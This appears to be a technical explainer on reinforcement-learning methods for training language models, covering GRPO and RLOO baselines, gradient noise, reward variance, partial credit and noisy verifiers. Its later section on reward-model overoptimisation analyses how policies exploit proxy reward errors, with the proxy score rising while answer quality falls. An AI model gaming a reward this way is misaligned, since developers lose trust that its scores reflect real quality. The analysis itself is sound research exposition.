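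When a batch contains several prompts, dividing by σ gives extra weight to very hard and very easy ones, so *Olmo 3* omits the division. With 16 rollouts per prompt, GRPO doubles the advantages when 8 are correct (σ = 0.5) and multiplies them by 4.1 when 1 or 15 are correct (σ = 0.242).

Dividing by the standard deviation gives GRPO a different objective from RLOO, which maximises the average success rate. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Davis and Recht that GRPO maximises an arcsine transformation of the expected reward. For right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, GRPO divides the gradient ∇*p* of a prompt's success rate *p* by √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which gives the gradient of 2 arcsin √*p*. On that scale, raising a success rate from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as raising one from 50% to 51%. Whether that is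 desirable depends on what the developer wants from hard prompts.

Dividing by σ can also exaggerate tiny differences between graded rewards. If a reward model gives 16 essays on opportunity cost scores between 1.79 and 1.81, the division makes these differences count as much as the gap between right and wrong answers. Wei and colleagues found that group standard deviations can differ by orders of magnitude when rewards are continuous, and for this reason they mostly used Dr. GRPO in their simulated control tasks.

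### How much noise is too much?

Averaging *B* independent estimates divides the variance by *B*, so the standard error is √(*V*/*B*), and four times the batch halves it. Whether the remaining error matters depends on the length of the average gradient. The gradient noise scale compares the two:

$$\nu = \frac{V}{\|\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\|^2}$$

When *B* equals ν, the noise in the batch gradient is on average as large as the signal. Rollouts from the same group aren't independent because they share a prompt and a baseline, so Wei and colleagues treat each group as an independent unit, then convert the result to a noise scale per rollout.

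They also derive how the noise affects the direction of the update. If the estimator is right on average, the cosine of the angle between the batch gradient and the true gradient is about 1/√(1 + ν/*B*). If ν is 4,096 in the running example, a batch of 1,024 rollouts gives a cosine of 0.45, an angle of about 63 degrees. Quadrupling the batch to 4,096 rollouts reduces the angle to 45 degrees, and quadrupling it again to 16,384 reduces the angle to about 27 degrees.

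Wei and colleagues tested this formula on two simulated control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and making a two-legged robot run. They used about two million trajectories to estimate the true gradient, and the formula's median error was 0.015 for the pendulum and 0.003 for the runner. When they lengthened the task 40-fold, from 5 actions to 200, GRPO's noise scale rose 41-fold for the pendulum (from 13 to 533) and 28-fold for the runner (from 144 to 4,032), which is close to linear growth. The experiments support the theory, but the policies were tiny networks, and Wei and colleagues did not measure noise scales in the language models they trained.

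A trainer can estimate ν without knowing the true gradient, because the squared length of a batch gradient averages ‖∇*J*‖² + *V*/*B*. Measuring this average at two batch sizes gives two equations that can be solved for *V* and ‖∇*J*‖². If the average is 5 at 1,024 rollouts and 2 at 4,096, then *V* = 4,096 and ‖∇*J*‖² = 1, which is the case above. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) applies this 2018 method to pretraining with batches of 1 and 64. It averages both quantities over 4,096 batches before dividing, because a single measurement is too noisy.

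The best batch size can differ from the noise scale. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes an ideal range in which a larger batch reaches the same performance with the same number of rollouts but fewer updates. Beyond a critical batch size, extra rollouts bring diminishing returns. *Two Clocks* (2026) finds that this critical size falls as the learning rate rises.

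The learning rate should also depend on the noise, since a noisy gradient justifies only a small step. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Sheng and Zheng, 2025) derives a rule that multiplies the noise-free learning rate by *P*/(*P* + ν), where *P* is the number of prompts in the batch. When ν is much larger than *P*, quadrupling the number of prompts justifies almost quadrupling the learning rate. The rule minimises an upper bound on the loss, not the loss itself, but adding it to RLOO and GRPO improved both in the paper's experiments on a 4-billion-parameter model.

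### A gradient made of pairs

Quadrupling the batch can mean more prompts or more rollouts per prompt, and the two don't reduce the noise equally. To separate their effects, Zhou and colleagues rewrite the RLOO gradient for one prompt as an average over all pairs of rollouts:

$$\hat g_{\text{RLOO}} = \binom{G}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j} \tfrac{1}{2}\,(S_i - S_j)(r_i - r_j)$$

Statisticians call an average like this a U-statistic and have had a theory of its errors since 1948. Pairs with equal rewards contribute nothing, so in the group with 4 correct rollouts, only the 4 × 12 = 48 pairs that match a correct rollout with a wrong one count, out of 120. The formula then reduces to 0.2 times the difference between the average *S* of the correct rollouts and the average *S* of the wrong ones. A habit that is equally common in correct and wrong rollouts cancels out, apart from sampling noise.

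Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, use the theory to split the expected squared error of a batch of *P* prompts with *G* rollouts each into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g - \nabla J\|^2 = \frac{c_1}{P} + \frac{c_2}{PG} + \frac{c_3}{PG(G-1)}$$

Here *c*<sub>1</sub> measures how much the true gradient differs between prompts. The constant *c*<sub>2</sub> measures the rollout noise that would remain if the baseline were each prompt's exact success rate. The term with *c*<sub>3</sub> is the extra noise from estimating that baseline from a few rollouts.

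Gong and colleagues estimated the constants on five tasks, using only the parameters in the last four of the model's 28 layers to save computation. The ratio *c*<sub>3</sub>/*c*<sub>2</sub> was between 0.91 and 1.01 on all five, so an estimated baseline adds roughly 1/(*G* − 1) to the rollout noise, or about 30% in a group of 4 and 6% in a group of 16. Zhou and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern by measuring the error of gradients on 500 arithmetic questions for three versions of a 0.5-billion-parameter model. REINFORCE without a baseline always had the largest error. With 8 rollouts per question, the group baseline was close to the exact success rate, and with 32 or more the two were almost indistinguishable.

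On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, *c*<sub>3</sub> was 291 times *c*<sub>1</sub>. With that ratio, about 90% of the squared error in the running example, which has 64 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt, would come from rollout noise, and about 5% each from the choice of prompts and the estimated baseline. Using 256 prompts would cut the squared error to 25% of its original value, and using 64 rollouts per prompt instead would cut it to 27%.

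For a fixed number of rollouts, larger groups improve the baseline but allow fewer prompts. The error is smallest at *G* = 1 + √(*c*<sub>3</sub>/*c*<sub>1</sub>). With the measured ratios, this optimum is about 4 for converting numbers between bases, 18 for GSM8K and 24 for DAPO-Math, a harder set of maths problems. The error changes little near the optimum, and on the GSM8K figures, any group size from 8 to 32 gives a squared error within about 5% of the minimum.

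The training results seem consistent with such a shallow optimum. Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with six group sizes, five times each. Groups of 32 did best at almost every checkpoint, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. Gong and colleagues re-estimated the best size during training, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 45.1% on ten maths benchmarks. Fixed groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64 reached 43.7%, 44.2%, 41.4% and 44.5%. The theory doesn't explain the dip at 32, so scores probably vary by a few points between runs, and the 0.6-point lead over the best fixed size is weak evidence that re-estimating helps.

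### The mean reward is not the quietest baseline

Zhou and colleagues also prove that, in large groups, no baseline that depends only on the prompt gives a lower error than the group mean. The proof assumes that the squared length of a rollout's gradient is uncorrelated with its reward. Without that assumption, the best baseline is a different number. The average gradient doesn't depend on *b*, so minimising the variance means minimising E[(*r* − *b*)²‖*S*‖²]. Setting the derivative with respect to *b* to zero gives

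$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[r\,\|S\|^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|S\|^2\right]} = \mathbb{E}[r] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(r, \|S\|^2\right)}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|S\|^2\right]}$$

This is an average reward in which rollouts with long gradients count for more, because an error in the baseline adds the most noise through them. In the toy model, the correct answer is rare and has the longer gradient, so the best baseline is 0.75 instead of 0.25. The estimate is then (1 − 0.75) × 0.75 = 0.1875 after a correct answer and (0 − 0.75) × (−0.25) = 0.1875 after a wrong one. The two estimates are equal, so there is no noise, which is possible only because the toy model has a single weight and two answers. In the group with 4 correct rollouts, if their squared gradient lengths were twice those of the 12 wrong ones, the best baseline would be 8/20 = 0.4. Huang and colleagues extend the formula to training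 with a KL penalty by first subtracting each rollout's share of the penalty from its reward.

How much the weighted baseline helps in practice depends on the correlation between reward and gradient length, and the evidence on that is mixed. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, assume there is none and report a statistical test in support. They then derive that RLOO's gradient variance on a prompt is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)/(*G* − 1), though their derivation considers only the gradients' lengths, not their directions. Li and colleagues argue for the weighted baseline because rollouts in the same group have very different gradient lengths, but that alone isn't enough. If long gradients are equally common among correct and wrong rollouts, the covariance is zero and the weighted baseline equals the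 mean.

### A baseline for every token

Li and colleagues go further and give each position in the rollout its own baseline. A rollout that has been predictable for 1,000 tokens may become erratic later, so its total gradient length is a poor guide to its noise at token 1,000. Their optimal token baseline weights each rollout's reward by the squared gradient length it has accumulated up to position *t*:

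$$B_t = \frac{\sum_i r_i\,W_t^{(i)}}{\sum_i W_t^{(i)}}, \qquad W_t = \sum_{j\le t} \|s_j\|^2$$

Computing every token's gradient separately would take far too much computation, so the method replaces ‖*s<sub>j</sub>*‖² with 1 − 2π(*y<sub>j</sub>*) + Σ<sub>*v*</sub> π(*v*)², where π(*y<sub>j</sub>*) is the probability of the sampled token and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The model has already computed these probabilities. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, sampling the likely one adds 0.0002 to *W* and sampling the unlikely one adds 1.96.

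The baseline is optimal only under some strong approximations. The exact solution contains products of the gradients of different tokens, and storing all of those gradients is impractical. Li and colleagues replace the products by assuming that token gradients within a rollout point in similar directions. This is hard to reconcile with the result behind the horizon bound, also used in their appendix, that the gradients of different tokens are uncorrelated on average. They also assume that rollouts to the same prompt will accumulate similar amounts of gradient in the future. The computed baseline includes the rollout's own reward, which biases the gradient. With the group mean, this bias only rescales the gradient, but here the weight on that reward depends on the tokens sampled, so the bias can also change the gradient's direction. The bias shrinks as the group grows.

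The method therefore has to be judged by training results. Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems in a single response, and a 7-billion-parameter model to solve them by writing and running Python code over several turns. Both setups used groups of 16. The table gives each run's highest score on two years of the AIME competition, averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

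| Baseline | AIME 2025, one response | AIME 2024, one response | AIME 2025, with Python | AIME 2024, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.3% | 31.4% | 18.5% | 27.6% |
| RLOO | 24.4% | 29.0% | 20.1% | 25.0% |
| Weighted, one per prompt | 30.1% | 33.1% | 21.2% | 30.6% |
| Weighted, one per token | 30.3% | 37.3% | 28.1% | 41.5% |

The largest gains came with Python, where rollouts to the same prompt vary most in length. Much of the difference came from stability. Under the other baselines, the gradient's norm surged after hundreds of steps and accuracy collapsed, while runs with the token baseline kept improving. With the token baseline, groups of 4 rollouts also performed about as well as groups of 32, and using the smaller groups cut total tokens by 66% for single responses and 68% with Python.

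These results are good evidence that the training recipe works, but weaker evidence that it works because it lowers variance. Li and colleagues measured variance with the same probability-based stand-in that they used to build the baseline, so their plots can't show whether the variance of the true gradient fell by as much. The ablations offer some indirect support. Training collapsed early when Li and colleagues kept the token baseline but used rollout length as the stand-in, so the choice of weights matters.

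## Why can an accurate reward leave the model with nothing to learn from?

The training signal comes from differences between rewards. If a scorer gives every rollout for a prompt the same score, training can't favour one over another, even when every score is correct. Better baselines and larger batches reduce noise, but they can't help when there is hardly any signal.

### Reward variance and gradient variance

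Reward variance is how much the reward differs between rollouts of the same policy on the same prompt. Training needs this variation. Gradient variance is the batch-to-batch noise in the estimated gradient, and it hinders training. A larger batch reduces gradient variance but doesn't change reward variance, which depends only on the prompt, the policy and the scorer.

With right-or-wrong rewards, the reward variance appears directly in the gradient. As before, *S* is the gradient of a rollout's log-probability. Write *S̄<sub>c</sub>* for its average over correct rollouts and *S̄<sub>w</sub>* for its average over wrong ones. Only correct rollouts earn a reward, so the expected gradient is *p S̄<sub>c</sub>*. Since *S* averages zero over all rollouts, *p S̄<sub>c</sub>* = −(1 − *p*) *S̄<sub>w</sub>*, and therefore

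$$\nabla J = p\,\bar S_c = p(1-p)\,(\bar S_c - \bar S_w)$$

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is the reward variance. A reward of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so its variance is *p* − *p*². *MLLM-as-an-Annotator* (2026) shows the same for the rewards within a group. The variance peaks at 0.25 when *p* = 0.5 and falls to zero at *p* = 0 and *p* = 1. At *p* = 0.01 it is 0.0099, so if correct and wrong rollouts differ as much as they do at *p* = 0.5, the gradient is about 1/25 as long. The noise also shrinks, but more slowly. Under Nguyen and colleagues' approximation, RLOO's gradient variance is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), while the squared gradient is proportional to [*p*(1 − *p*)]². The gradient noise scale is therefore about 25 times larger at *p* = 0.01 than at *p* = 0.5.

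### Why ranking accuracy isn't enough

Reward models give graded scores, but they can run into the same problem. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a minimum for the training time *t*<sub>γ</sub> needed to raise the expected reward on a prompt by an amount γ:

$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; c\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

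The term in brackets is the reward variance under the starting policy π<sub>0</sub>, averaged over the training prompts. The factor *c* depends on γ, the KL penalty, the maximum rollout length, and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. Cutting the reward variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to gains in both the true reward and the reward model's score.

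The proof shows that both the initial gradient and its higher derivatives are small. The higher derivatives matter because a gradient that starts small could otherwise grow quickly. The proof also assumes that every update uses the exact gradient, so the slowdown would remain even with unlimited rollouts.

Developers usually test a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it puts in the right order. Ranking accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Suppose a reward model scores four essays, listed from worst to best, 0.60, 0.61, 0.62 and 0.63. Its accuracy is perfect and its reward variance is 0.000125. Another model scores the same essays 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. It gets one of the six pairs wrong, but its variance is about 650 times larger.

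Multiplying all the scores by 100 would not help, because it would amplify the sampling noise as much as the signal. Razin and colleagues report that rescaling did not change the trends in their preliminary experiments, and they put reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

They also prove that for any simplified starting policy with a separate parameter for every possible answer, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which improvement takes arbitrarily long. There is also a reward model that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly but under which the policy improves quickly, because one good answer scores far above the rest. Accuracy still matters, since a policy can more easily exploit an inaccurate reward, but accuracy doesn't determine how fast the policy learns.

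The best reward model also depends on the policy. Suppose one reward model gives high scores only to essays that use a worked example, and another only to essays that begin with a formal definition. A policy that sometimes uses worked examples but almost never begins with a definition would get varied scores from the first model and nearly constant scores from the second. A policy with the opposite habits would get the reverse. Razin and colleagues prove that the best reward model can differ between two policies even when both start with the same expected true reward.

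### Experiments with reward models

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using RLOO on general chat prompts. Because human ratings are expensive, they used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, in place of the true reward. They trained five reward models to imitate ArmoRM, using different mixtures of the policy's answers and answers from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order.

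The squeezed reward had perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11. The five trained reward models correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers, but their variances ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. Yet the policy's true reward rose much more slowly under the squeezed reward than under less accurate models. In the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on one proxy worked better than training on the true reward, which had a variance of 0.26. With longer training, the gains from a proxy level off sooner than those from the true reward and can reverse.

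After one training pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of them designed to have low reward variance, so they are better evidence that low variance can slow training than of how often this happens.

Another experiment used four public reward models, of up to 8 billion parameters, to train several policies of up to 3 billion parameters. The best reward model differed between policies. One Gemma-based model produced the highest reward variance for every policy and the largest rise in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest rise in true reward.

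Picking a reward model before training is still difficult. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four policies with 13 reward models. They adjusted ranking accuracy to discount mistakes about answers that score below the policy's average, since training generally makes those answers less likely anyway. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

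### When every rollout gets the same score

A verifier can be perfectly accurate and still produce no reward variance, because on a hard prompt it correctly marks every rollout wrong. If the rollouts are independent, the probability that a group of *G* rollouts is degenerate is the chance that all succeed plus the chance that all fail:

$$P(\text{degenerate}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The table gives this probability for groups of 16 and the average number of tokens needed to get one correct rollout if each rollout is 8,000 tokens long.

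| Success rate *p* | Reward variance | Chance of a degenerate group | Average tokens to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 98% | 8 million |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 85% | 800,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 44% | 160,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.188 | 1% | 32,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.003% | 16,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.048 | 44% | 8,400 |

If all 64 prompts in the running example had a success rate of 0.05, about 28 groups per step would be degenerate, and 3.6 million of the 8.2 million tokens would provide no reward signal. The average success rate can hide this problem. If the model always solves half the prompts in a training set and never solves the other half, the average is 50%, but every group is degenerate.

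A degenerate group can still change the model if the objective includes a KL penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 190 maths problems that the model had solved in all or none of 512 attempts, and the penalty dominated the updates. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such updates can cause drift or even unlearning on hard prompts.

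All-wrong groups are common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model produced a correct rollout for fewer than half the problems in DAPO-Math, with 32 attempts at each. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-wrong groups and relative performance across training checkpoints. This correlation doesn't show that all-wrong groups lower performance, because a weaker model would also fail more often. A trainer can discard degenerate groups and sample other prompts, but it still has to generate the discarded rollouts in full, as *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out.

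### The cost of a first success

On average, the first correct rollout takes 1/*p* attempts. At *p* = 0.001 and 8,000 tokens per rollout, that is 1,000 attempts and 8 million tokens for one prompt, nearly as many tokens as a whole step of the running example. But there is a 37% chance that all 1,000 attempts fail, and a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3,000 attempts, or 24 million tokens.

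Larger groups don't reduce the expected number of rollouts needed to get a correct answer, because each rollout still has the same chance of success. With groups of 16, the expected number of successes per group is 0.016, so the prompt would have to come up about 63 times on average before one group contained a correct answer, far more than R1-Zero's 1.6 passes over its questions. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training as stalling when this expected number, *Gp*, is far below 1 on most prompts.

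In an experiment on a single hard problem, Qu and colleagues often saw no reward until the model succeeded by chance, after which training quickly reinforced the solution. On a larger set of hard problems, they tested two ways to make chance successes more common by encouraging more random outputs. A bonus for randomness and a looser clipping rule each made the outputs increasingly random, but neither made noticeably more problems solvable.

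Trainers can instead move rollouts from one prompt to another, or use denser signals such as distillation and process rewards. They can also change the final reward or the task.

### Partial credit for code

For programming tasks, the reward can be the pass rate, which is the share of tests a program passes. Sixteen failed programs with different pass rates then no longer form a degenerate group. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared this reward with an all-or-nothing one in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained for 768 steps with the same batch as the running example, 64 problems with 16 rollouts each. The table gives the share of test problems solved in one attempt and the share solved at least once in 16 attempts, both averaged over two benchmarks.

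| Starting model and method | One attempt, all-or-nothing | One attempt, pass rate | 16 attempts, all-or-nothing | 16 attempts, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

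In the first of these runs, the pass rate sped up early learning, but this advantage later disappeared. The two rewards gave the same outcome, solved or unsolved, on 97% of the training problems.

The pass rate did produce varied scores, so a lack of reward variance can't explain the result. Li and colleagues think the problem is the direction of the updates. They took 392 problems for which no rollout in the group passed every test and made one small update using the pass rate. The update barely changed the model's probability of producing a known correct program.

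A language model then compared the failed programs with the correct one. On 225 of the 392 problems, the pass rate rewarded a program with an unsuitable approach while penalising one that needed only a small fix. In one case, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, while a program closer to the right method failed them all because of a logical error. The labels depend on the judge, and the measurement follows only one correct program per problem. Still, both analyses suggest that a program that passes more tests isn't reliably closer to a solution.

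*Beyond Binary* (2026) argues for giving harder tests more weight. Li and colleagues tried a version of this and got 40.4% on one attempt, slightly below the all-or-nothing reward. Starting with the pass rate and then switching to all-or-nothing gave 40.6%, also no improvement.

However, the same two-stage approach worked much better in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which used puzzles in an invented programming language, including a family that a 4-billion-parameter model never solved in 128 attempts. The model learned nothing from an all-or-nothing reward, and it soon stopped improving with the pass rate alone. When the researchers switched from the pass rate to all-or-nothing, the model solved less than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%. On a harder family, the model never reached a first full solution, even with the pass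 rate. These puzzles share a method, so solving one can help with all the others, which may explain why the approach helped more here than on Li and colleagues' mixed problems.

Partial credit can also keep the policy from learning the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that if a mediocre answer is much more likely than the best one, training can concentrate on the mediocre answer and stall for an arbitrarily long time. They tested this with prompts that set two constraints. When the model already met one constraint much more often than the other, giving 0.5 for each could teach it only the easier one, while rewarding only full success could teach both. When the constraints were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. In some exceptions, partial credit succeeded and the strict reward failed, so starting success rates are a useful but imperfect guide to choosing between them.

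### Easier prompts and hints

Easier prompts can teach a skill that the hard ones require. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find a path through a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never succeeded when trained on these graphs alone. When half the training graphs had five branches of five nodes, it learned to solve the large ones too. Graphs with only two branches did not help, because the model learned to check two branches and then answer. Mixing all the sizes worked, so the trainer does not have to guess the right difficulty.

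Maths problems gave the opposite result. When Qu and colleagues added easier problems to a set of hard ones, the number of hard problems solved rose faster at first but levelled off below the level reached by training on the hard set alone. They attribute this to ray interference, in which training keeps improving the model on problems that already earn rewards and neglects the rest. Sun and colleagues found that practice problems' similarity to the target matters as well as their difficulty. They compared two equally hard sets of practice puzzles, and only the set that involved matching patterns, like the target puzzles, led to success. The graph task fits this explanation, since its small and large versions require the same search.

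A hint makes a hard prompt easier without changing the verifier. If a hint raised the success rate from 0.001 to 0.05, the average number of tokens needed for a first success would fall from 8 million to 160,000. Qu and colleagues use the opening of a human-written solution as the hint, choosing the shortest opening from which the model succeeds at least once. They train on equal numbers of prompts with and without hints, because the model must eventually solve the problems unaided.

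The test used problems that the starting model had failed 128 times in a row. Training with hints made about 10% more of these problems solvable without hints. The best accuracy on competition maths was 58%, compared with 48% for the starting model, though that gap includes whatever reinforcement learning without hints would have added.

The transfer seems to depend on the model revisiting the hint. When Qu and colleagues told the model not to repeat or paraphrase the given steps, it solved more problems with hints but fewer without them. The method also requires a written solution for each hard problem, whereas ordinary RLVR needs only the final answer.

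## What does training do when the reward is wrong?

The effect of a scorer's mistakes depends on whether the policy can learn to cause them. Random mistakes mostly slow training. But if a mistake depends on something the policy can write, such as a style that a reward model overrates, the reward can keep rising while the answers get worse.

### Overoptimising a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy is optimised against a learned reward model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They used these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy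 score kept rising.

They optimised the policy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

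The constant α describes the early gains and β the damage from further optimisation, and each method has its own values. The peak is at *d* = α/(2β) for best-of-*n* and at *d* = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup> for reinforcement learning. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-*n* would peak at *d* = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 samples. The policy would be back at its starting quality at a divergence of 16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

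Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the policy could move further before its answers got worse. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A KL penalty made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run early, but didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors have to grow as the policy moves away from the proxy's training data. For instance, longer answers may be better within the range that labellers saw and worse beyond it. Independent noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing high proxy scores partly selects for positive noise. The gold score then still rises, but more slowly than the proxy score.

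Overoptimisation also happens without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on preferences. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

Collecting new preferences on the current policy's answers and retraining the reward model helps more. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this for four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. Results were best when each new reward model trained on the preferences from all rounds so far. The gains shrank after the third round for most methods, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Averaging several reward models can also help. According to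 *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles are more robust when their members differ in pretraining and not only in fine-tuning, but all members still share some failures.

How far a policy can safely move also depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper bound on the gain in true reward:

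$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2aM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, *K* the permitted KL divergence, *M* the number of comparisons, and *a* the share of possible responses relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds roughly log(*aM*), more optimisation can't raise this ceiling but can still exploit the proxy's errors. More data raises the ceiling slowly. If every response were relevant to every prompt, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by only about 40%.

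Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log *M* explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable score, but log *M* alone fitted almost as well, so the tests are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, so a KL limit of log(*aM*) may be too strict for a training run.

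### What random errors cost

A verifier can make two kinds of mistake. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong rollouts it accepts, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct rollouts it rejects. Let *c* be 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for a wrong one, and let *r* be the reward the verifier gives. If its errors depend only on *c*, then

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid c] = \text{FPR} + J\,c, \qquad J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

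The average reward on a prompt with success rate *p* is FPR + *Jp*. Subtracting this as the baseline *b* gives

$$\mathbb{E}[r - b \mid c] = J\,(c - p)$$

The false-positive rate cancels, and the expected advantage is *J* times what a perfect verifier would give. The expected gradient therefore points in the right direction but is only *J* times as long as it would be with a perfect verifier. *J*, which statisticians call Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong rollouts equally often.

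The noise doesn't shrink in proportion to the signal. Suppose FPR = 0.1, FNR = 0.3 and *p* = 0.5, so *J* = 0.6. The verifier accepts 40% of rollouts, and the reward variance is 0.24, compared with 0.25 for a perfect verifier. If the size of a rollout's gradient is unrelated to its reward, gradient variance is proportional to reward variance. Matching the precision of a perfect verifier then requires (0.24/0.25)/0.6² ≈ 2.7 times as many rollouts. In the running example, that means about 2,730 rollouts per step instead of 1,024, or 21.8 million tokens instead of 8.2 million.

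Two verifiers with the same *J* can require very different numbers of rollouts. A verifier with a false-positive rate of 0.4 and no false negatives has *J* = 0.6, and so does one with a false-negative rate of 0.4 and no false positives. On a hard prompt with *p* = 0.05, under the same assumption, the first multiplies the number of rollouts needed by about 14 and the second by only 1.7. Out of 100 rollouts, the first would reward 38 wrong ones along with the 5 correct ones. On an easy prompt with *p* = 0.95, the two multipliers swap.

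Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what such errors do over a whole GRPO run. Let *w* be the probability of a wrong answer, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the verifier's rewards. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct answer, one kind of wrong answer and no sampling noise,

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

Every factor on the right except *J* is positive, so wrong answers die out if *J* is positive and take over if it is negative. At *J* = 0 there is no systematic change. As long as *J* stays positive, reward errors change how fast the policy learns but not the final outcome. With a KL penalty, the policy instead settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower *J* leaves it with more wrong answers.

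To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems for 1,410 steps and flipped the verifier's verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table gives its accuracy afterwards, averaged over five runs.

| *J* | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
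| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The change around *J* = 0 is clear. False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same *J*, as the calculation above predicts for a model that starts with a low success rate. The noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't show that they eventually catch up.

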